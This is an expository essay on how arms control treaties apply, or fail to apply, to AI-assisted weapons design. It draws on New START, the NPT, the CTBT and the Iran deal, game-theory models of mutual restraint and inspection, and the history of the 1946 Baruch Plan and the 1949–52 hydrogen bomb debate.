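# Arms Control and AI-Assisted Weapons Research

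## What arms control limits, and what AI-assisted weapons research changes

Arms control is agreement among states to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Since 1945, governments have applied it mainly to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they have set up standing bodies to oversee the agreements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define the term broadly enough to cover agreements on anything from research to battlefield use. Existing agreements are narrower, and nearly all depend on things an inspector can count or a sensor can detect, such as missiles in silos, kilograms of uranium or the shock wave of a test.

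AI-assisted weapons research is the use of AI to propose, simulate, select or test weapon designs. Much of it happens on computers, before there are any weapons to count. In October 2025, a nominee for a post at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and builds American warheads, told senators that the agency already used AI in maintaining and modernising every warhead in the stockpile. The nominee's written answers listed "design optimization" among the uses (The Washington Times, 2025).

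### From idea to deployment

In *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022), the NNSA divides the life of a warhead into seven phases. In Phase 1, officials study whether a proposed weapon would work and survive, and what compromises the warhead would need to suit its missile or aircraft. In Phase 2, they assess whether the idea is feasible, then settle the design, schedule and cost. Engineers develop and test the warhead in Phase 3 and adapt the design for factory production in Phase 4. Phase 5 produces the first units. Phase 6 covers production in quantity, delivery to the armed forces and maintenance, which can last decades. Phase 7 is retirement and dismantlement.

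Designers use simulation from the first sketches onward, not in a separate phase, and return to it when an old warhead needs new parts. In 2022 every American warhead was in Phase 6 or 7, and the newest type, the W88, dated from 1988. Design work still continued, because refurbishing a warhead repeats the whole sequence on a smaller scale, starting with a concept assessment and a choice among design options. A country working on its first bomb would face much the same steps, but it would also have the large task of making or obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium, probably while the designers were still at work.

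### Where each agreement applies

The table sets the main agreements against those stages, with their standing in December 2026.

| Agreement | What it limits | Stage it reaches | Who checks | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Deployed US and Russian long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Deployment | The two parties | Expired 5 February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Manufacture or acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them | Material and production | IAEA | In force |
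| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Nuclear explosions | Explosive testing | CTBTO | Not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Toxic chemicals held for hostile purposes | On paper, development onward; in practice, production and stocks | OPCW | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Germs and toxins held for hostile purposes | On paper, development onward | No inspectorate | In force |
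| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | All nuclear weapons work by its members | Development onward | No inspectorate of its own | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to forgo nuclear weapons, and safeguards let the other members check whether a country is complying. The accounting covers nuclear material, so it does not record a bomb design stored on a hard drive. Safeguards have sometimes failed to detect even physical facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the IAEA's older system, built around facilities that governments had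 declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

The CTBTO, also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The first article of the treaty behind the organization, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but not simulation. The treaty is not yet in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of them, including the United States and China, had not done so as of September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

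The rules for chemical and biological weapons work differently, partly because an earlier ban failed. Before the First World War, European states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead, which, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, the rule technically allowed. Because people can design around a ban on a specific device, the modern conventions define weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical or a germ counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for peaceful or protective ends, so a new molecule can fall under the ban as soon as someone intends it for harm. Both conventions also forbid "development" outright.

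The treaties therefore apply to weapons design in law, but inspectors do not check compliance at that stage. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of declared stocks, and neither task involves examining researchers' files. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors.

### New START and the language of limits

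New START was the last treaty to cap the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and its limits took full effect in February 2018. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and a combined total of 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each could have at most 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

These limits are quantitative, meaning they restrict how many weapons a state may have. Qualitative limits restrict what kinds of weapon a state may develop, test or deploy, and New START had few of them. It let each party decide the make-up of its own forces and expressly permitted modernisation and replacement. A party that saw a new kind of strategic weapon emerging on the other side could raise the question in a joint commission, but it had no veto. A missile began to count under the treaty when it first left the factory, and a bomber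 when its airframe came out of the assembly building. The limits did not cover anything before that point, including research and design.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It relies partly on national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors, which observe from outside the other side's territory. New START combined these with notifications and inspections. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, so the United States knew where to point its satellites. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, provided that inspectors could still see how many there were. This let inspectors count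 the warheads without learning anything about their design.

Lamberth and Scharre, citing work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, report that states resist inspection because the openness that reassures a rival may also show the rival where to strike. Counting under covers addresses this problem by providing the reassurance without the targeting information. There is no obvious equivalent for a design file, because an inspector can't tell whether a simulation models a warhead without learning something about what it models.

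The type of limit also determines how closely the parties monitor research. START I required each side to share extensive data from its missa flight tests, so that the other could follow its missile development. Its successor, New START, did not restrict new types of ballistic missile and so no longer needed this data. The negotiators cut the exchange to at most five tests a year on each side, which greatly reduced one of the few sources of information about development work.

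Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and neither arsenal now has a cap. Africanews reported that the two governments agreed that month to start new talks quickly. They still carry out some older risk-reduction measures, such as giving advance notice of missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

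### The exceptions at the design stage

States have rarely tried to restrict research itself. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed several agreements on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of these was meant to stop the spread of the underlying science.

Two later agreements go further. The TPNW forbids its members to develop nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets "development" to include research and computer modelling. On that reading, the treaty is the widest design-stage ban on nuclear weapons in force. It had 74 parties at the end of 2025 (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026), but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, so it binds only governments that have already renounced nuclear weapons.

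The other exception applied to Iran. Under Section T of the first annex to the 2015 nuclear deal, which is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, Iran promised not to engage in "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The same section allowed the use of certain detonators and high-speed cameras for approved non-nuclear work, but made no such allowance for computer models of a bomb.

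Checking that promise proved very difficult. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) reviewed several hundred Iranian scientific papers, studied 157 closely and concluded that Iran was probably breaking the modelling ban under academic cover. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on a judgement about intent, and published articles are weak evidence of that. The papers described work with stated civilian or conventional military uses, and the three researchers say that cover stories for modelling are easy to invent and hard to see through. The ban has since lapsed, when Iran declared the deal at an end on 18 October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

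### AI in design and AI in command

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, use AI to help design targets for laser fusion, small capsules that must implode evenly. They ran tens of thousands of simulations on a supercomputer and used the results to train a machine-learning model called PROFESSOR. When a designer changes the target's shape, the model immediately predicts how the implosion will unfold, without a new simulation. R&D World reports that the NNSA's simulation programme funded the work. A fusion target is not a warhead, but replacing a slow calculation with a fast learned approximation would suit many design problems. NNSA (2026) announced that the agency has also flight-tested Aires Tide, a vehicle it developed with the help of AI.

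Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, sees nothing fundamentally new in AI-assisted weapons research. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he says in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. This is a fair objection, since weapons designers have relied on computers for decades. But AI may still change the pace of the work and the number of designs a small team can try.

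AI in nuclear command is a separate matter. The software helps people detect an attack, choose targets or decide on a response, and the weapons may be old ones. In early warning, for example, an AI system could search satellite and radar data and flag a launch sooner than a human analyst would, but it could also be wrong. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, recall that in 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening.

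Su and colleagues describe diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons as limited and centred on human control of nuclear use, the principle that people, not machines, decide whether to fire. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle in November 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, calls their statement low-hanging fruit because hardly any leader would want to hand over the decision anyway. The pledge is barely a concession, since it gives up little that either government had or wanted. Ford does allow that once an all-out nuclear war had begun, a government might see some logic in letting machines hunt the enemy's remaining weapons. But the pledge does not cover weapons research, so a government can keep it while using AI to design new warheads.

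### Two questions

How faster design affects the arms-control bodies depends largely on whether design is the slow step. A warhead designed in a week still needs plutonium, a production line and a missile. AI does not supply the plutonium, which the IAEA monitors. For a state that already has all three, the concern is breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. New START's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers was meant to prevent one form of breakout, the sudden loading of spare launchers. No comparable limit applies to finished designs that a state has simulated and stored, and a larger stock of them would give other states less warning.

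There is some reason to think that fear of such research could also lead governments to make concessions. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) concluded that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Weapons research on computers seems to meet the second condition well, because satellites cannot detect simulations. But fear can just as easily push a government to speed up its own research, and the NNSA nominee who described the agency's use of AI to senators presented it as a source of "continued advantage over U.S. adversaries".

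## When fear of a new weapon gives a government reason to concede

Whether a government responds to a rival's weapons research with an offer or a bigger programme of its own depends largely on what it fears. It may fear that the rival will get the weapon first and gain from it. It may also fear a shared hazard, which is harm that the research may do to both sides, whoever owns the result. For example, fallout from a test drifts across borders, and a stolen design may reach people whom neither government can deter.

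Fear of a rival, by itself, gives a government reason to develop a weapon faster. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the case for a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb, or "super": "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Opponents of the programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Both sides were considering the same rival, but they disagreed about how much damage its success would do.

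The argument that fear can produce concessions relies on the shared hazard instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that extreme risks common to both sides can move even rival powers to cooperate, though perhaps only if each can verify what the other is doing. One of their examples is the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

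1. The government believes that the research is likely to succeed, and soon enough to matter to the people in office.
2. It believes that the research endangers its own country even if its own scientists win.
3. It expects to lose more from that danger than it would gain by being first.
4. It expects the rival to hold back too, so that its own restraint actually lowers the danger.
5. It can check on the rival, and let the rival check in turn, without giving away secrets worth more than the agreement.

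A frightening test may persuade a government that the danger is real, but it does not show that the rival will hold back, or that anyone could tell whether it had. The Cuban missile crisis is weak evidence on this point because the missiles were already on the island, where American aircraft could photograph them, and a design calculation cannot be observed that way.

### A game between two states

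A small game with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the rival. Two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their weapons research or race. If both restrain, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 4 from its lead and the other loses 6. If both race, each loses 2, because both spend money and neither gets ahead. If one or both race, each state also loses H, a shared hazard that is the same size in either case.

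| What happens | Payoff before the hazard | H = 3 | H = 5 | H = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both race | −2 | −5 | −7 | −10 |
| This state restrains and the other races | −6 | −9 | −11 | −14 |

At H = 3, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other shows restraint, and −5 instead of −9 if the other races. Both states therefore race and end up at −5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

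Once H is above 4, a lead is no longer worth the danger, and the game becomes what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt. The hunters eat best if they all wait for the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will wait goes after a rabbit instead. If p is the probability that a state assigns to the other's restraint, its own expected payoff is −(1 − p)(6 + H) from restraint and p(4 − H) − (1 − p)(2 + H) from racing. Restraint is better when p > 4/H. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will do the same at H = 5, or more than 50% sure at H = 8.

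The general condition uses three more letters. G is the gain from racing alone, L the loss from being left behind and M the loss when both race, with L larger than M. Restraint is the better choice only if H is larger than G and

p > (L − M) / (H − G + L − M).

L − M is the extra loss a state suffers if it trusted a rival that raced. Fear of the rival enters the game mainly through this term, and a larger L − M raises the threshold. If faster weapons design lifts the lone racer's gain to 6 and the laggard's loss to 10 while the hazard stays at 8, the threshold climbs from 50% to 80%. If instead, at H = 5, earlier warning cuts the laggard's loss from 6 to 3, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, as it would if the hazard had grown to 8. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. These results fit Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the problem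 more strongly than anything else.

The hazard makes no difference to the choice of a state that expects its rival to race, because the danger then exists whatever that state does. Mutual racing is therefore stable at any level of H. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same in a far more detailed model of a pause in AI development, in which growing computing power also shortens the time available to respond to a secret advance. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, for some AI risks, a state that holds back alone may weaken itself while doing little to reduce the danger.

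Real negotiations differ from the game in several ways. The game's two states are equal, whereas a real state with a long lead may value it at much more than 4 and see no reason to stop. The game's states also choose only once. Over many rounds, a state that cheated at H = 3 would gain 1 and then lose 5 in each later round if the other side retaliated, so a patient government might hold back even at that value, unless a single lead could settle the contest. The game also treats each state as one person, without weapons laboratories, legislatures or elections. Finally, it assumes that both states agree on H. If one government puts it at 8 and the other at 3, the less worried government races whatever the other does, and the worried one races too once it knows this.

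Some governments may not consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building the railway. It compared the results if Britain alone, Russia alone, or both countries built a line, but omitted the case in which neither did.

### What inspectors learn

Even at H = 3, both states would gain from an agreement that neither could break, since each would get 0 instead of −5. They would gain even if there were no hazard, because the race is wasteful. This is an old idea in the field. *The Future of Arms Control* describes military preparations as a game in which potential enemies can both gain. Yet such agreements are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

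In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep inspectors out because inspectors might learn things that would help in an attack. They point out that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, since a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

In their model, state A watches and state B might arm. Under a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. Under an open deal, B also admits inspectors or hands over information. A closed deal is possible when

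δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates compared with its collapse. W is what B can expect once it has the weapon, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B risks by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what B hopes to gain, less the cost.

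Inspectors raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But A must also not learn so much from an open deal that it would gain more by attacking or out-arming B than by keeping the deal. A's need to catch cheating sets a minimum level of inspection, and B's safety sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would benefit from one. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, they could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

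Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it. AI-assisted design would therefore increase the need for monitoring wherever design is the slow step. They also find that a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, is easier to monitor than a ban on making that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while weapon-making is a small activity that a state can pass off as testing ordinary explosives. This difference helps explain why the 2015 Iran deal gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but provided no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

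Their most detailed evidence comes from Iraq. By 1996, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the sites of its Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reason to visit those sites because the office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

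Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if inspection had not carried this danger. That is hard to know, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the recordings are unusually good evidence that a government with no forbidden weapons can have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections. Britain's Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary because nobody could build a battleship in secret. For armies and air forces, France insisted on inspection, because a factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down, giving France reason to doubt British promises of protection. The powers did not agree on any limits for land or air forces.

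The American and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles are a closer comparison, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself. A later plan gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987. The Soviet leadership had also changed by then, so the new plan was not the only difference between the two rounds.

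These three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share indicates how important the cases are, but it isn't an estimate of how much spending could have been prevented by better inspection.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by telling A only whether B is complying. The IAEA and the OPCW work partly on this principle. Both sides must trust the inspectorate to keep secrets, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments a reason to doubt that an inspectorate could.

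### Telling a weapon from its civilian twin

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, such as the cargo ship or the nuclear power station. The similarity makes inspection more necessary, because an outside observer cannot easily tell permitted work from forbidden work. It may also make inspection more dangerous, depending on what else an inspector would see.

A nuclear energy programme is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme, since the same enrichment plant can supply a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's army. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the proposed nuclear safeguards to steal industrial secrets. They raised no wider military objection, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

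Space weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, and inspections risked revealing sensitive information. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that information revealed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk. By then, satellites served conventional forces and private companies as well as nuclear planners, so an inspector could learn far more.

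The two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, during these talks, so poor relations cannot be the only reason the satellite talks failed. By then, missiles in hardened silos looked different enough from civilian space rockets on open launch pads that satellites could tell them apart.

A computer used for weapons research is more like the satellites than the silos, because an inspector with access to its code might also see unrelated work on the same machine.

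### How to judge the cases

The cases in the following sections end in very different results, only some of which restrict weapons. The scale below ranks the kinds of result from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Talks fail or never begin | Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 |
| Statement | Governments declare a shared principle or aim | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use, 2024 |
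| Communication channel | Governments agree to inform or warn each other | Advance notice of missile launches |
| Unverified limit | Governments accept a limit without an adequate way to check it | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Verified limit | Each side can check the limit, through inspectors or by its own means | New START |

The interwar naval treaties count as verified, although they had no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could track battleship construction. A high place on the scale does not prove that anyone made a concession, since a verified cap set above what both sides planned to build requires neither side to give anything up. Each case therefore also needs an account of what a government had or wanted and then gave up.

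Fear can explain a concession only if the timing fits. The government should have learned of the danger before it changed its position, and the change should not have been under way already. This is hard to establish when several events happen close together. For example, the United States announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence research programme, in 1983, and a new Soviet leadership with its own reasons to negotiate took office soon afterwards.

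The next evidence to consider is what decision-makers said. Private records deserve more weight than speeches, because a leader who wants to embarrass a rival can talk in public about a common danger or propose inspections that both sides would refuse. The records should also show whether decision-makers feared a danger to both sides or only a rival's victory. Fear of a rival's victory is a reason to race, or perhaps to seek a limit on the rival, but it isn't evidence that they saw a shared danger.

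A government may have other reasons to concede even when the timing of its concession and its own statements suggest fear of a new weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue, often together: disarmament, stability and advantage. It finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government seeking advantage would try to restrict the weapons in which its rival is stronger and protect its own best programmes. Such a bargain might look like a response to shared danger, so it matters what each side gave up. Better satellites could also make an old proposal acceptable without any change in fear, and a government short of money might welcome a limit simply to save money.

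Another explanation is domestic politics. Vaynman argues that elections, scandals and new leaders can help negotiations by making a rival less predictable. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes unsure, and may risk a deal with intrusive monitoring. In the game above, this corresponds to a higher p. At H = 8, raising p from 10% to just over 50% would make restraint the better choice, even with the same weapon and hazard. Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 missile treaty. Soviet advisers were writing memos in late 1986 about President Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, but Vaynman acknowledges that there are few precise accounts of how Soviet leaders interpreted it.

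A treaty that follows a tense period is not enough to show that fear led to the concessions. Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, observe that states have reached agreements both when relations were tense and when they were better. Failures to reach agreement therefore matter as much as treaties. If leaders privately feared a shared hazard and still gave up nothing, that would count against the argument, but a list of successful negotiations would omit it.

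## The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb, 1946 to 1952

In November 1945, three months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the new weapon and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. If shared fear were enough to make governments give up a weapon, the conditions in 1945 were favourable, because the destruction was recent and only one country had any bombs.

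The American government asked five consultants to work out how international control could function. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its only physicist. The group answered to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, so historians call its work the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

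### Ownership instead of inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) agreed unanimously after seven weeks that there was no security in the plan most people had in mind, in which nations would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check on them. Power and bomb programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what the owners intended. Guarding a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would take about 300 inspectors, who would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that capable people would want such a job. They also thought that a pure police force would fall behind the science and so be unable to search intelligently for a factory that ran on an unfamiliar principle.

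Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium ore and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, under licence, power reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. If a government then opened its own uranium mine, the mine itself would be illegal, so nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. Other countries could treat the mine as a "red light" and act while there was still time.

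The scheme relied on the fact that any secret programme would have to obtain uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

The consultants also listed research on atomic explosives as a dangerous activity. They proposed to give the Authority a monopoly on this research rather than ban it, because they thought ignorance about future weapons was itself dangerous and an Authority that did no such research might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. This makes their plan one of the few serious attempts to control weapons research itself. But the plan would give the least warning of secret research, since a few physicists could work on a design in an ordinary office. This weakness was tolerable because a design was useless without uranium, and the consultants believed that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

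They thought a government might one day seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and that international guards could not prevent it. They therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have similar facilities. In the previous section's game, this would reduce a state's loss from trusting a cheat, so the state would need less confidence in the other side before holding back.

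### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and its monopoly on explosives research but made two important changes.

One of Baruch's changes concerned punishment. The consultants had wanted early warning and had left the response to other countries. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance, and insisted that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto them. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant belonging to the Authority might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. This was an awkward admission, because spreading the plants around the world would create that shortcut.

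Baruch's other change was to specify when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. The newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* describes a draft agreement that would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. States would have to destroy their stocks within three months, and only the United States had any.

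| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International ownership of dangerous activities | International ownership of dangerous activities | A treaty banning the weapon |
| Response to violations | Other countries act, alone or together | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Severe penalties in each state's own law, within six months |
| End of American bombs | At a stage to be decided | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months |

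Most of the argument was about the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". The veto probably mattered less than the order of steps. Punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant war or something close to it under any voting rule, and countries could still invoke their right of self-defence. But the veto gave the Soviet government real protection in an organisation where it was usually outnumbered.

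Soviet policy did change that autumn, and the cables behind the change survive. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, complained in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Joseph Stalin to approve permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. The change is poor evidence of a concession made from fear, because it repaired a weak debating position and committed the Soviet Union to little while the two sides disagreed about everything that had to come first.

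On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report that followed the American terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, understated the disagreement by describing the veto over punishments as the only major point of difference. At the same meeting, Gromyko again called for a prompt convention banning the bomb, whereas the majority wanted the ban inside the larger control treaty. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

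### Stopping the hydrogen bomb before a test

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government began to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "super", which uses an atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen. No country had built one, so governments had a chance to stop it while it was still being researched.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met in October with Oppenheimer as chairman. None of its members would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They expected its explosion to be hundreds of times as large as that of existing bombs. Designers could make it larger still by adding cheap hydrogen fuel, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They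 argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and they were alarmed by the possible global effects of radioactivity from even a few such bombs.

The committee also recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons and high-priority studies of new plants for producing fissile material, so the six weren't proposing general disarmament. The committee was willing to give up the super partly because it thought the American stock of atomic bombs was an adequate answer to a Soviet super.

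Two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, preferred a conditional offer. They suggested in a separate annex that the president invite other nations to pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect that another country was nearing a test, even without any control machinery.

They were confident because a nuclear explosion throws out radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, whereas no foreign government could observe a calculation. American aircraft had collected such debris from the Soviet atomic test less than two months before the committee met. Debris from a super would presumably be at least as easy to find.

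A pledge whose violation only a test could reveal would be worth little if scientists could perfect the weapon without testing it. The committee had considered this and found that no experiment short of an actual test would add much confidence in a design, that theory could not settle whether it would work, and that a workable model might take many tests. A government could therefore break the pledge in its laboratories for years and still not know whether its design worked. This argument depends on the limits of calculation in 1949, and better simulation would weaken it, as later test bans showed.

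The super also needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors, but tritium production would have been a poor warning sign because the committee itself wanted tritium to boost ordinary atomic bombs.

The case for a crash programme that Jervis quotes shows that supporters of the hydrogen bomb feared the Soviet Union more than the dangers of the weapon itself. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the bomb might be critically useful against a large enemy force. He added that people had also called the atomic bomb a weapon of unprecedented destruction before it existed. On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The civil defence official J. J. Wadsworth later quoted this order in *Statement by Acting FCDA Administrator J. J. Wadsworth*.

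Nobody had presented the Fermi-Rabi offer to Moscow. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear policy, Rabi had wanted to try for something close to a thermonuclear test ban and to develop the bomb only if that failed. Both the scientists who opposed the bomb outright and the officials who wanted it disregarded the idea.

In 1952, a State Department panel on disarmament met while the first American thermonuclear test was already in preparation. The Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, suggested as an illustration that the United States could agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. This was what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which Washington would learn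 whether the Soviets kept their word without sending anyone into their territory.

A test would still have left other countries some time to respond. American planners expected their first device to weigh about 80 tons, and thought that even if it worked, they would be roughly 18 months away from a weapon they could stockpile.

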